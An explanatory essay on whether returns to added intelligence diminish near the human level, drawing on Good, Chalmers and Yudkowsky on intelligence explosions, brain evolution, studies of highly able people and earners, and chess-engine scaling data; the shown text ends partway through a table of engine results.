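# Do returns to added intelligence diminish near the human level?

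## What is invested, what is returned, and what "human level" means

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies have so far made their systems more capable by investing more computing power, data and research in them. Forecasters disagree about how much capability each further unit of investment will add as systems reach and pass the ability of the best human thinkers. It might add as much as before, somewhat less, or almost nothing. Forecasts of how fast AI will advance, and how far ahead of people it can get, depend heavily on the answer.

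Cognitive investment means the resources used to get more or better thinking: computing power, data, research labour, improved algorithms or, in animals, larger brains. The marginal return is the extra output from one more unit of investment. Returns diminish when later units add less than earlier ones, as when the hundredth adds less than the tenth. Nearly everyone in the dispute accepts that this happens eventually, but they disagree about where it begins and how steep the decline is.

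### From Good's explosion to Yudkowsky's three scenarios

The debate goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the statistician I. J. Good. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

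This argument rests on what the philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), calls a proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Chalmers uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. Getting from AI+ to AI++ requires the thesis. If every generation of machines is 10 per cent more intelligent than its maker, 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold gain. But the thesis might fail, as in Chalmers's example where a 10 per cent gain leads to only 5 per cent in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Those gains continue indefinitely but compound to only about 21 per cent.

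Chalmers thinks the thesis has some plausibility. He suggests that Alan Turing's design ability was only a little greater than an average person's, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designs nothing important. In a later reply to 26 commentaries on *The Singularity*, Chalmers called the thesis the key issue and was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had concentrated on it. He also repeated a parody from a teacher in a Berkeley audience, in which people train a superteacher who is better at teaching than anyone alive. Training teachers is part of teaching, so the superteacher trains a still better one, and a "teaching explosion" follows. Few people would expect that, presumably because the pupil's brain limits what better teaching can add. The parody has the same form as Good's argument, so whether an explosion is likely must depend on some fact about the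 returns to designing machines rather than on that form.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute asked what "returns on cognitive reinvestment" an AI would get by putting the results of its thinking back into larger, faster or better-designed thinking. He illustrated the question with the first nuclear reactor, which physicists started up in Chicago in 1942. Its behavior depended on k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produced. A reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. The Chicago pile ran at 1.0006, and its neutron count doubled every two minutes.

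Yudkowsky then sketched three futures with a metaphorical k. In the "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1. Most search problems are exponentially large, so an AI that spends an amount of work w on improving itself gains only log(w), and reinvesting the gain hardly helps. With w at 100 and logarithms to base 10, the first round yields 2, and a second round starting from 102 yields 2.009. In the "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1, as it has been, loosely speaking, for the world economy, and growth quickens gradually as AI takes over more of the work. In the "intelligence explosion", k is well above 1, because an AI can do something no human inventor could, which is to spend the proceeds of its inventions on a bigger or better brain. (Yudkowsky also appeals here to the record of human evolution.)

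Even with logarithmic returns, though, intelligence can keep growing. A post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy assumes that each round of improvement builds on the last instead of starting from the same base. If the speed of improvement is proportional to the logarithm of the intelligence already reached, intelligence grows over time T roughly as T log(T). This is only slightly faster than linear growth, which casts doubt on Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

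In online discussions of AI, sceptics often ask why, if returns must diminish at some level of ability, that level should lie far beyond the cleverest people rather than somewhere around them. One common answer is that a brain's limits, such as its food supply and the width of the birth canal, do not apply to a computer. Chalmers adds that it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to hit an upper bound on intelligence. Both answers address how high intelligence could go, but they leave open how much each further gain would require. Even if the limit is very distant, returns could shrink badly long before anyone gets near it.

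Past growth alone does not settle this question, because the many records of it that Yudkowsky listed show different patterns. Exponentially more computing power gives a fixed chess program roughly linear gains in playing strength, while Intel's exponentially growing research spending produced chips that improved exponentially, with a shorter doubling time than the spending. He concluded that nobody should expect a "single grand law" to cover every kind of cognitive investment.

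### Four curves

Four simple formulas cover most of what people have in mind. Here I is the amount invested, in any unit, and we compare 10 units with 100.

| Curve | Output | Marginal return | Output at I = 10 | Output at I = 100 | Fall in marginal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | I | 1 | 10 | 100 | none |
| Power law (square root) | I^0.5 | 0.5 × I^(−0.5) | 3.16 | 10 | 3.16-fold |
| Logarithmic | log10(I) | 0.434 / I | 1 | 2 | 10-fold |
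| Saturating | 1 − 2^(−I/10) | 0.0693 × 2^(−I/10) | 0.5 | 0.999 | 512-fold |

On the linear curve, ten times the investment gives ten times the output, and the last unit adds as much as the first.

In a power law, multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by another fixed factor. If output is the square root of investment, a tenfold increase in investment always multiplies output by about 3.16, whether investment rises from 10 to 100 or from a million to ten million. The exponent, 0.5 in this case, is also the curve's elasticity, the percentage change in output that follows a one per cent change in input. Exponents above 1 give increasing returns.

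With logarithmic returns, each tenfold increase in investment adds one unit of output, rather than multiplying output by a constant factor as a power law would. The investment required therefore grows exponentially with output. *better than logarithmic returns to reasoning*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses whether thinking time follows this pattern. A plan made in one second may be weak and a plan made in five minutes reasonable. A day of thinking improves it further, but by the end of a year the returns have diminished greatly.

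Only the saturating curve has a ceiling, a best performance that no amount of investment can exceed. Every 10 units of investment halve the remaining distance to it. When investment rises tenfold again, to 1,000, the square root rises to 31.6 and the logarithm to 3, while the saturating curve's distance from its ceiling of 1 is too small to measure.

People in the debate loosely describe marginal returns as "flat", or as diminishing "gracefully" or "superlinearly". One workable reading compares the fall in the marginal return with the rise in investment. Marginal returns are flat on the linear curve. They diminish gracefully, or sublinearly, if tenfold investment cuts them less than tenfold, as with the square root. They diminish superlinearly if the cut is more than tenfold, as on the saturating curve. The logarithm is exactly on the border, so one person can call it graceful because output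 never stops growing, while another can cite it as a prime example of a fizzle. "Flat" is the easiest of these words to misread, because flat marginal returns mean that each added unit of investment raises output as much as the last, whereas a flat output curve means that added investment achieves nothing.

### From resources to capability, and from capability to results

Spending must first produce a more capable system, and that system must then produce the results people want. Each step has its own returns curve, and a steep curve in one step can make up for a shallow curve in the other.

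*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats AI progress as a chain of such conversions and multiplies the elasticities along it. If capability rises with the square root of computing power (an elasticity of 0.5) and results rise with the square of capability (an elasticity of 2), the product is 1. Ten times the computing power then gives 3.16 times the capability and ten times the results, so results grow in proportion to computing power despite the diminishing returns in capability. If results rise only with the square root of capability, the product is 0.25, and ten times the computing power gives 1.78 times the results.

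The sceptical arguments apply to different steps in this chain. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a critique by the philosopher David Thorstad addresses the conversion of hardware into performance. The best circuits held 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many. This exponential growth in hardware brought only linear gains on chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) addresses the conversion of reasoning into results. It argues that in open-ended, realistic settings, "additional reasoning ability faces *diminishing returns*", partly because many practical questions contain uncertainty that no reasoner can remove. Someone could accept Thorstad's point and still expect a modest gain in performance to be very valuable, or accept that more reasoning achieves little in such settings and still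 think it easy to produce.

Returns to capability may be steep in some kinds of work. Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence*, an essay about AI that modestly exceeds people, describes a programmer who plans a project with twice as many steps as it needs and takes twice as long on each. The project takes four times as long as it should, and large projects have many more than two layers at which skill can compound in this way. In other work, greater skill makes no difference. A worker on an assembly line cannot move faster than the line, and a crane limits even an excellent operator. An input like this, which no amount of thinking can replace, is a bottleneck. AI research mixes creative leaps with routine labour and long waits for hardware, and the essay leaves open whether a superintelligent system would be three times as productive as people at it or a thousand times. That range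 has not narrowed much since, and Cunningham and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that "the returns to intelligence" were still poorly understood.

It also matters which capability improves. Cunningham and colleagues separate a narrow ability to improve algorithms from the broad abilities that raise economic output, and show that the narrow ability could accelerate without economic output doing the same. Chalmers earlier made a similar distinction between a capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming, and the capacities people care about, such as science or making peace. He leaves open how closely the two kinds of capacity increase together.

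### More minds, faster minds and better minds

A company with extra computing power can run more copies of an existing AI system or build a better one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to models that treat these as interchangeable. The standard economic model of research measures all researchers in a single unit of efficiency, so it implies that enough first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and so separates efficiency, which is output per unit of computing power on tasks that AI can already perform, from capability, which is the share of tasks it can perform at all. Extra copies complete more of the tasks that AI can already perform, but they don't expand the range of those tasks. The Second Thoughts essay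 observes that even a million Einsteins on a single project would spend much of their time on routine work or waiting for experimental results.

Yudkowsky's example is a chess game that Garry Kasparov played over the internet in 1999 against "the World", a team of more than fifty thousand people, about five thousand of whom voted on a typical move. The team played far better than its strongest individual members could have, but Kasparov still won after four months and 62 moves. Kasparov was reading the team's public discussions, as Yudkowsky later acknowledged, which weakens the evidence. The lesson is also hard to apply to machines, because the people on the World team could share only words and votes, while AI systems could copy a skill directly from one to another.

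In *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of teams of people and AI systems, more competent members raise a team's output but don't change its best size, whereas better coordination makes larger teams worthwhile. If copies of an AI coordinate better than people do, the returns to adding copies should diminish later than the record of human committees suggests.

Speed is another substitute for quality of thought. Chalmers imagines a being that achieves in one second what the Manhattan Project achieved with hundreds of geniuses over five years. Its abilities would be far beyond people's even if none of its individual thoughts were. Faster thinking also avoids a limit on what adding researchers can achieve, since many discoveries have to be made in sequence. Yudkowsky thinks an extra decade helps human science more than extra scientists do. However, a fast mind would still have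 to wait for slow experiments.

"Human level" is ambiguous. Chalmers uses "AI" for a system that matches an average person and "AI+" for one that outperforms the best person, and in many fields the gap between the average and the best is enormous. The more useful benchmark is the human frontier, the performance of the best people at a task. It also needs to specify whether those people work alone, in teams or with tools, because an AI system can outperform every individual scientist and still fall short of a good laboratory.

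Where the best people are on the curve matters as much as its shape. If they are at 10 units on the saturating curve above, a machine could still double their output. If they are at 100, it could add only a tenth of one per cent.

### Why the output scale matters

The shape of a curve also depends on the output scale, the unit used to measure the return. If the saturating curve shows the share of questions that a system answers correctly, the share rises from 0.5 to 0.999 between 10 and 100 units of investment, and most of the later investment looks wasted. If the return is instead the average number of questions per mistake, it rises from 2 to 1,024 over the same range, doubling with every further 10 units. The same system and investment therefore produce a curve that levels off on one scale and grows exponentially on the other.

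Chess is a milder case. In its rating system, a fixed gap in points means the same chance of winning at any level of play. If a program gains a fixed number of points with each doubling of computing power, its rating grows logarithmically with computing power, but its odds of beating a given opponent grow as a power law, because each doubling multiplies those odds by the same factor. Whether the gains in Thorstad's argument are "linear" may also depend on the units.

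Chalmers saw that this also affects Good's argument. If the argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it almost certainly fails on some rescaled version of that measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. He therefore restricts the argument to measures that fit people's intuitive sense of intelligence. This restriction is fairly loose, because people have little basis for intuitions about intelligence above the human range. Tadepalli makes a similar point about the level of AI technology, which "has no natural units".

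A claim about the shape of returns is informative, then, only if the output scale matters in itself. Money earned, patients cured and hours of skilled work completed matter in themselves, while test scores and rating points mostly do not. Returns can differ sharply between the two kinds of scale. *Increasing returns to effort are common*, a memo from the non-profit Lightcone Infrastructure, describes a winner-takes-all competition, in which extra effort is worth more to someone who is already trying hard. A contestant just behind the leader may need only a few more rating points to win the entire prize.

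## Human brains: evolution and differences between people

People who expect returns to run out near the human level often point to evolution. Humans owe their dominance over other animals to intelligence, so natural selection should have favoured cleverer individuals for as long as extra cleverness helped them to survive and raise children. If selection stopped at roughly the present level, the argument goes, extra intelligence must have stopped paying there. (The AI researcher François Chollet also places people near an optimum, though on grounds of learning efficiency.)

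### Brain growth from Australopithecus to Homo sapiens

*Australopithecus*, a small upright ape that lived in Africa from about 4.2 million years ago, had a brain of about 450 cubic centimetres, slightly larger than a chimpanzee's. *Homo erectus*, which appeared about 1.9 million years ago, averaged roughly 900, and *Homo sapiens*, which appeared about 300,000 years ago, averages roughly 1,350. Brain size therefore grew by about 450 cubic centimetres twice, first over some 2.3 million years and then over about 1.6 million.

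Yudkowsky uses this record to argue against the "intelligence fizzle". If each gain in intelligence had required exponentially more selection than the one before, the second step should have taken far longer than the first. He puts the two intervals at 3.2 and 1.8 million years, and neither set of dates shows anything like a tenfold slowdown. He admits that three named species are arbitrary markers, and that intelligence might have improved more in the first interval than in the second. He answers that other traces of intelligence, such as throats shaped for speech, tools and campfires, also seem to show steady or slightly accelerating progress. He is judging this by eye, and describes it as waving his hands.

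Brain volume measures an investment rather than a return, so a brain could grow steadily while each added cubic centimetre contributed less and less. Yudkowsky instead infers returns from the body's energy budget. The human brain makes up about 2 per cent of body weight but uses roughly 20 per cent of the body's energy. In a species near evolutionary equilibrium, one more unit of energy should add about as much to reproductive success in the brain as in the immune system, or selection would shift energy from one to the other. If a mutation let the brain do the same work on 19 per cent of the body's energy, and more thinking hardly helped, selection would direct the saved energy to other uses and the brain would shrink. Hominid brains grew instead, even though most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees probably lies in how the brain works rather than in its size. Economists call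 this pattern the Jevons paradox, by which more efficient lamps can raise total spending on light.

In a simple model of this argument, a brain that grows as its wiring improves is a sign that returns to thinking diminish more slowly than a logarithm, or "gracefully". Let s be the size of the brain, a the efficiency of its wiring, and c the burden of each unit of size, so that the amount of thinking is a × s. If the benefit is the natural logarithm of the amount of thinking, the net benefit is log(a × s) − c × s. This is greatest at s = 1/c, so better wiring leaves the best size unchanged. If the benefit is the square root of the amount of thinking, the best size is a/(4c²), and doubling the efficiency doubles it. If the benefit saturates, large gains in efficiency eventually reduce the best size.

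But the model holds c fixed, and c probably fell. Meat and cooking made energy easier for our ancestors to get, which would have enlarged the brain under all of these curves. Brain growth therefore rules out less than Yudkowsky suggests.

He also argues that if each step towards human intelligence had been much harder than the last, slower species should have had time to catch up. Chimpanzees, for instance, could have acquired a simple protolanguage while hominids were slowly evolving full grammar. Among the millions of poisonous species, none has far better poison than all the rest, yet a single species dominates by intelligence. However, humans did once have close competitors, which died out. Neanderthals, whose brains were at least as large as ours, still lived in Europe 50,000 years ago.

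Another objection is that selection on brains may have become far more intense after *Homo erectus*, perhaps a thousand times more, because people increasingly competed with one another by thinking. A great deal of selection could then have produced a modest improvement in a short time. Yudkowsky replies with two formulas from population genetics. If a new mutation raises its bearer's expected number of offspring by a small fraction s, its chance of spreading to the whole population is about 2s. If it does spread, it takes about 2 × ln(N) / s generations in a population of N. With an advantage of 1 per cent and a population of 10,000, the chance is 2 per cent and the spread takes about 1,840 generations, or 46,000 years at 25 years each. With an advantage of 0.1 per cent, the chance is 0.2 per cent and the spread takes about 460,000 years. So if each further improvement had brought only a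 tiny benefit, the evolution of intelligence would almost have stopped.

Yudkowsky allows one exception: where people compete for mates or status, being only slightly cleverer than the rest may bring many more offspring. This exception may matter more than he allows, since many anthropologists attribute the growth of the human brain to social life among humans. Still, the fossil record gives no positive sign that gains were becoming exponentially harder on the way to *Homo sapiens*. That record covers only evolution up to humans. For intelligence beyond that level, Yudkowsky argues separately that he knows of no reason why the difficulty of building it should rise sharply just after the human level.

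### Why stopping does not show that the benefit is small

Brain size seems to have levelled off. Yudkowsky accepts that selection has not pushed strongly for larger brains in very recent evolutionary history, and he thinks the benefits of more thinking or more brain may have flattened compared with earlier periods. Sceptics can fairly cite this, but it doesn't support the conclusion they draw.

Evolution stops increasing a trait when the fitness gained from a little more of it equals the fitness lost. Suppose that s units of intelligence add log s to fitness, and that each unit subtracts c through food needs, risk at birth and slower growth. The marginal benefit is 1/s, so fitness is highest at s = 1/c. The species therefore settles at 10 units if c is 0.1 and at 100 units if c falls to 0.01, although the benefit curve is the same in both cases.

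How far the stopping point moves depends on the curve. In the table, a species starts at 10 units on each of three curves from the previous section, and the cost then falls tenfold.

| Benefit curve | Best level before | Best level after | Benefit before | Benefit after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square root | 10 | 1,000 | 3.16 | 31.6 |
| Logarithm (base 10) | 10 | 100 | 1 | 2 |
| Saturating | 10 | 43 | 0.5 | 0.95 |

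We can't tell which row describes the species just from knowing that it stopped at 10 units. But the reply doesn't prove that large benefits lie ahead, since on the logarithmic curve, ten times the intelligence only doubles the benefit.

The limits on human brains may have little to do with the limits on machines. According to the traditional account of childbirth, a pelvis narrow enough for efficient walking limits the size of a baby's head. Yudkowsky thinks this would explain why nobody has a head three times the normal size, but he doubts that the limit is tight, because some people have unusually large heads and their mothers survived. The anthropologist Holly Dunsworth and colleagues challenged the traditional account more directly in 2012. They argued that birth comes when the fetus needs more energy than the mother's metabolism can supply, and they found no evidence that wider hips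 make walking take more energy. A newborn's brain is also less than a third of its adult size, so most of its growth happens after birth, when the pelvis no longer limits it. If the critics are right, food was the main constraint. Computers face neither limit, but their owners still have to pay for electricity and chips.

Evolution may also have produced less intelligence than would have been best for people as a group. A hunter who invents a better trap bears the biological burden of a large brain, while the neighbours can copy the trap without that burden. If the inventor keeps only a tenth of the benefit, the best amount of intelligence for an individual is 0.1/c, compared with 1/c for the group. An AI company that sells what its systems produce faces a similar problem, but it can use patents, secrecy and contracts to keep a larger share of the benefit.

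Harmful mutations are another reason to doubt that human intelligence is at a peak. New ones appear in every generation, and selection is slow to remove those that reduce reproduction only slightly. Such mutations probably cause some of the differences in intelligence between people. If so, even the most intelligent people carry some that lower their intelligence without any compensating benefit, so they are less intelligent than the existing human design allows.

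Evolution has also had little time to act on human intelligence since language made it more valuable. Language is commonly estimated to have begun between 50,000 and 150,000 years ago, though some researchers think it is far older. That is 2,000 to 6,000 generations, enough for one to three mutations, each with a 1 per cent advantage, to spread one after another through a population of 10,000. Many mutations can spread at the same time, but Yudkowsky points out that a mutation that helps only alongside another can't spread widely until the other is common. He thinks this is why human brains still look like enlarged chimpanzee brains.

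Ancient DNA suggests that selection relevant to intelligence continued after farming began. In 2024, Ali Akbari, David Reich and colleagues reported on the genomes of more than 8,000 people who lived in western Eurasia during the past 14,000 years. Over that period, genetic variants now associated with higher intelligence-test scores and more years of schooling became more common. If those variants did raise intelligence in the past, intelligence there was not at a stable peak when farming began. But the associations come from modern industrial societies, and the variants might have spread because of effects on health or behaviour unrelated to thinking.

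More recently, selection seems to have reversed direction. Augustine Kong and colleagues found in 2017 that variants associated with longer schooling had become slightly rarer among Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990, because carriers had fewer children. Longer schooling presumably did not make those carriers less useful to others. The mathematician John von Neumann, Yudkowsky's example of the far end of human ability, had one child. Selection depends on how many descendants people leave, so it is weak evidence about how much extra intelligence adds to proofs, inventions or income.

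### Achievement among the ablest 1 per cent

Psychologists have measured those results directly, by testing young people and recording what they achieved decades later. The best-known project, the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY), began in the United States in 1971 and has followed more than 5,000 people in five cohorts, according to Lubinski and Benbow's *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years*. Four of the cohorts came from talent searches in which children of 12 or 13 took the SAT, a college entrance exam meant for students about four years older. The SAT was hard enough to separate these children, nearly all of whom would have got top marks on an ordinary school test. The project recruited the fifth cohort in 1992 from graduate students in top-ranked American programmes in mathematics, engineering and physical science.

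*Intellectual Precocity* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2021) reports on over 2,300 participants who had all scored in the top 1 per cent for their age. The researchers divided them into quarters by score. More than 25 years later, people in the top quarter were much more likely than people in the bottom quarter to have a doctorate, a patent, a scientific or literary publication, or an income in the top 5 per cent. Even the bottom quarter did far better than the general population, in which under 2 per cent earn a doctorate and about 1 per cent obtain a patent. Lubinski and Benbow conclude that there is no threshold beyond which more ability stops mattering. They attribute the popular belief in such a threshold to studies that used tests too easy for their subjects, small samples, or outcomes too common to separate good careers from exceptional ones.

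Among people in the top 1 in 10,000 for mathematical or verbal reasoning, achievement is higher still. Lubinski and Benbow give figures for 320 of them from SMPY and 259 from a similar programme at Duke University. By about the age of 40, 44 per cent of the SMPY group and 37 per cent of the Duke group had doctorates, and 15 and 9 per cent had patents. Nearly all had estimated IQs of 160 or more, four standard deviations above average. The SMPY patent rate is about 15 times that of the general population, roughly what would follow if each standard deviation of ability doubled a person's chance of having a patent. But comparing only these two rates doesn't show where the increase occurs, and most of it might come below the top 1 per cent. Counting only whether someone has a patent also misses part of the return at the top, because a member of the Duke group with 43 patents counts the same as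 someone with one.

High scorers get into better schools and universities more easily, which could explain some of the pattern. Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2008), in *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity*, therefore grouped 1,586 people in the top 1 per cent by the level of their highest degree. Among those with bachelor's degrees, those with master's degrees and those with doctorates, people with higher mathematics scores at 13 were more likely to have a patent or scientific publication.

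High scores at 13 are not the only route to such careers. *Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades*, by Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues, compares 380 people who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 as children with 586 of the graduate students in the fifth cohort. By their mid-thirties the two groups had achieved similar success. This does not necessarily show that extreme ability adds little, because the graduate students had already shown enough interest and persistence to enter their programmes, while the children had only done well on a test.

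Such selection flattens the apparent return to ability. Suppose a programme scores applicants from 1 to 10 for ability and for drive, and admits anyone with a total of at least 14. Every combination of scores is equally common among applicants, and later success equals the total. Admitted students with 5 for ability must have 9 or 10 for drive, so their total averages 14.5. Those with 10 for ability can have anything from 4 to 10 for drive, so their total averages 17. Five extra points of ability therefore add an average of five points of success among applicants but only 2.5 among admitted students. Grouping people by degree should have weakened the pattern in the same way, which makes the rising patent and publication rates within each degree group more impressive. SMPY has selection problems of its own, though. Most of its participants came from families that entered them in talent searches,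 and many received special teaching afterwards.

Representative samples avoid that problem. Brown, Wai and Chabris (2021), in *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?*, used data from 1957 onwards on 48,558 people in four cohorts from the United States and Britain. Most relations between ability in youth and later education, work, health and social life were either linear or close to zero. Ability explained between 0.2 and 25.6 per cent of the differences between people, depending on the outcome. Allowing for a curved relation explained a further 0.1 per cent on average. The study found no point beyond which higher scores stopped helping. Results for job performance are similar. *Understanding the functional form of the relationship between childhood cognitive ability* cites a meta-analysis in which only 5 to 6 per cent of studies found a nonlinear relation.

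Such samples provide a lot of evidence about people with an IQ of 120 but very little about the most intelligent people. Among 48,558 people, about 486 are in the top 1 per cent and about five are in the top 1 in 10,000. A sharp change in slope among those five would hardly affect the overall fit.

### Top earners in Sweden, Finland and Norway

Sceptics most often cite evidence from Sweden. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compares the conscription test scores of 59,000 men with their wages. The men took the test at 18 or 19, and the wages date from ages 35 to 45 (Fortune, 2023). Average ability rose strongly with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and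 the Future of Work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025) cites this plateau as evidence that returns to intelligence diminish, but its main argument is that thinking needs physical inputs to be useful.

The Swedish graph shows the average ability of people at each wage. Returns to ability are measured the other way round, by the average wage of people at each level of ability, and this can keep rising even where average ability stops rising with wage. Suppose there are 1,000 able people and 9,000 others. Half of the able people get good salaries and 1 per cent become very rich, compared with 5 per cent and 0.1 per cent of the others. Able people then make up 53 per cent of both income groups (500 of the 950 people with good salaries and 10 of the 19 who are very rich). Average ability is the same in the two groups, as on the Swedish plateau, even though able people are ten times as likely as the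 others to become very rich.

Neighbouring countries do not show the plateau. Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, repeated the analysis on Finnish conscripts, with 336,000 men in the most restrictive sample. The Finnish and Swedish results were very similar for the lower 90 per cent of earners, but above that the Finnish curve became steeper. Men at the 80th percentile of earnings averaged about the 60th percentile on the test, men at the 90th averaged the 68th, and men in the top 1 per cent averaged the 80th. The curve steepened even though Finland's statistics office replaces the highest wages with a single typical figure, which should have flattened it near the top.

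Bernt Bratsberg, Ole Rogeberg and Terviö then extended the work to Norway, with over 350,000 men from each country. Their abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), describes almost the same pattern in both. The top 1 per cent of earners scored about one standard deviation above median earners, and scores rose most steeply with earnings at the top. Some high scorers earned very little, but very low scorers were almost absent among the highest earners.

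Terviö could not explain why Sweden differed. Entrepreneurs might report income as capital gains rather than earnings, and countries may draw that line differently. Sweden also tests men before military service begins, including some who never serve, and some future high earners may not have tried hard. Two large datasets contradict the smaller Swedish one, so the Swedish plateau is a poor basis for a general claim about intelligence. But the Finnish and Norwegian results are not clear evidence of rising returns either, because many high salaries are winner-takes-all prizes, which people can win with a slight edge in ability even if it makes little difference to their work.

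### Why an IQ scale does not give the shape of returns

A deeper problem for all of these studies is that IQ scores are based on ranking people. Test makers give the test to a large sample, put the results in order, and assign scores so that they form a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. A score of 115 is higher than about 84 per cent of people's scores, 130 is higher than 97.7 per cent, and 145 is higher than 99.87 per cent. Because the spacing between scores comes from the choice of a bell curve, nothing guarantees that the step from 130 to 145 is the same amount of intelligence as the step from 100 to 115.

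Stretching the top of the IQ scale and compressing the bottom would turn a straight line between IQ and achievement into a curve without changing anyone's rank. Suppose that output doubles with every 15 points, from 1 unit at 100 to 16 at 160, so that returns appear to accelerate. Without any change in the people or their work, a test maker could make returns appear constant by making the score proportional to output, or diminishing by making it the square of output.

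Terviö's Finnish data show a milder version of this with real earnings. When both ability and earnings are in percentiles, the relation is almost a straight line from the 15th to the 90th percentile of ability, with a slight steepening at the top. With earnings in euros, the steepening is more visible. Military tests add a further problem, because both countries summarise ability on a nine-point scale whose highest score originally covered about the top 4 per cent. On that scale the best of 25 men and the best of a million get the same mark, so it cannot show what happens near the human frontier. (In Finland the more detailed scores gave nearly the same curve.)

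These objections do not undermine the findings about thresholds. If people with higher scores achieve more at every level, that remains true however the scale is stretched or compressed. But an IQ scale has no unit of intelligence, so it cannot show whether the gains per unit grow or shrink. It also does not measure the resources that go into producing intelligence. Human brains are all built to much the same plan, and nobody knows what it would take, in neurons, energy or anything else, to raise a person's IQ from 130 to 145.

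Brain size is the nearest available measure of investment, but it is a poor one. Yudkowsky gives a correlation of about 0.3 between brain size and IQ, part of which may come from childhood nutrition or disease. That correlation accounts for about 9 per cent of the variation in IQ. Some people have brains a quarter larger than average without being superintelligent, so extra size alone does not bring a dramatic gain. Von Neumann's scientific output was many times the average, but his brain was not even twice the normal size. Large differences in achievement can evidently arise from small differences in how a brain is organised. This is encouraging for anyone trying to improve an AI system's design, but it doesn't show how much they would gain by making the system larger.

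## Chess engines: what more computing buys beyond the world champion

Chess programs, or engines, are easier to study than human brains. A tester can double an engine's computing power or thinking time, then count the games it wins. The results cover play from weak amateur level to far above the world champion.

Chess ratings use a system devised by the physicist Arpad Elo. A player who is d points ahead of an opponent should score 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) per game on average, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A 14-point lead gives an expected score of 52 per cent, a 70-point lead about 60 per cent, and a 200-point lead 76 per cent. An adult beginner might have a rating of 600 and a typical grandmaster about 2,500. Magnus Carlsen reached the highest rating of any person, 2,882, in 2014.

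### Thirty years from club player to champion

At the end of 1968 the program Mac Hack VI had a rating of 1,529, about average for an American tournament player. Chess 4.6 reached 2,040 in 1978, Belle played at a level of 2,363 in the 1983 US Open, and Deep Thought managed 2,745 in a 1988 tournament where it beat a grandmaster. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 to 2.5. Programs therefore took about 29 years to get from the average club player to the champion, gaining roughly 45 points a year. (American and international ratings differ somewhat, so this is approximate.)

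Chess engines' improvement did not slow noticeably when they reached the world champion's level. The ratings of the best home-computer programs rose in a nearly straight line over the years, and in 2006 a program on an ordinary desktop machine beat the then world champion, Vladimir Kramnik. But over the same period computers were getting exponentially faster and programmers were improving the software. Testers have to hold the program fixed to measure the return on computing power alone.

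### What each doubling adds

The usual method is to play an engine against a copy of itself with twice as much time. The table shows part of such a test with Houdini 3, a leading engine of 2013. The ratings assume a rating of 3,200 for Houdini at the largest search size, about 4 million positions per move. If that guess is wrong, all the ratings shift by the same amount.

| Positions searched per move | Estimated rating | Points gained by doubling |
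|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1,280 | 303 |
| 16,000 | 2,100 | 208 |
| 128,000 | 2,643 | 136 |
| 256,000 | 2,779 | 134 |
| 512,000 | 2,913 | 115 |
| 2,048,000 | 3,121 | 79 |

Human champions, rated about 2,850, fall between the fourth and fifth rows. Doubling the computing at that level added well over 100 points, less than half of what it added for a very weak player but more than it added at higher ratings. The gain from each doubling declines smoothly, with no sudden drop at the level of human champions. Ratings therefore rise more slowly than the logarithm of computing, and this was already true at the level of a club player.

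In the late 1970s, Ken Thompson, who built Belle at Bell Labs, played versions of it against each other that differed only in how many plies, or single moves by one side, they looked ahead. Looking four plies ahead instead of three won 16 points out of 20. Thompson reckoned that each doubling of speed was worth about 100 rating points, but found that the gains shrank above a rating of 2,000. He still guessed that 12 or 13 plies would be enough to compete for the world title, even though the shrinking gains could have suggested that engines would level off among strong amateurs. Deep Blue looked about 12 or 13 plies ahead in 1997.

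In a 2013 study of an earlier version of Houdini, Diogo Ferreira found a steadier gain of about 66 points for each extra ply, up to a depth of 20. Each ply multiplies the number of positions by a roughly similar factor, so a constant gain per ply is close to a logarithmic return on computing. The exact shape of the returns evidently depends on the engine and the test.

The gains from more computing are much smaller above the human range. In October 2021 a tester gave engines an average of one second per move on a single processor core, then doubled the time repeatedly.

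| Engine | Approximate rating | 1 to 2 seconds | 2 to 4 | 4 to 8 | 8 to 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit 2.1 | 2,700 | 121 | 114 | 124 | 112 |
| Wasp 1.02 | 2,900 | 120 | 106 | 89 | 71 |
| Stockfish 11 | 3,500 | 88 | 81 | 74 | 54 |
| Komodo Dragon 2.5 | 3,650 | 52 | 43 | 35 | 24 |
| Stockfish 14 | 3,700 | 38 | 35 | 15 | 24 |

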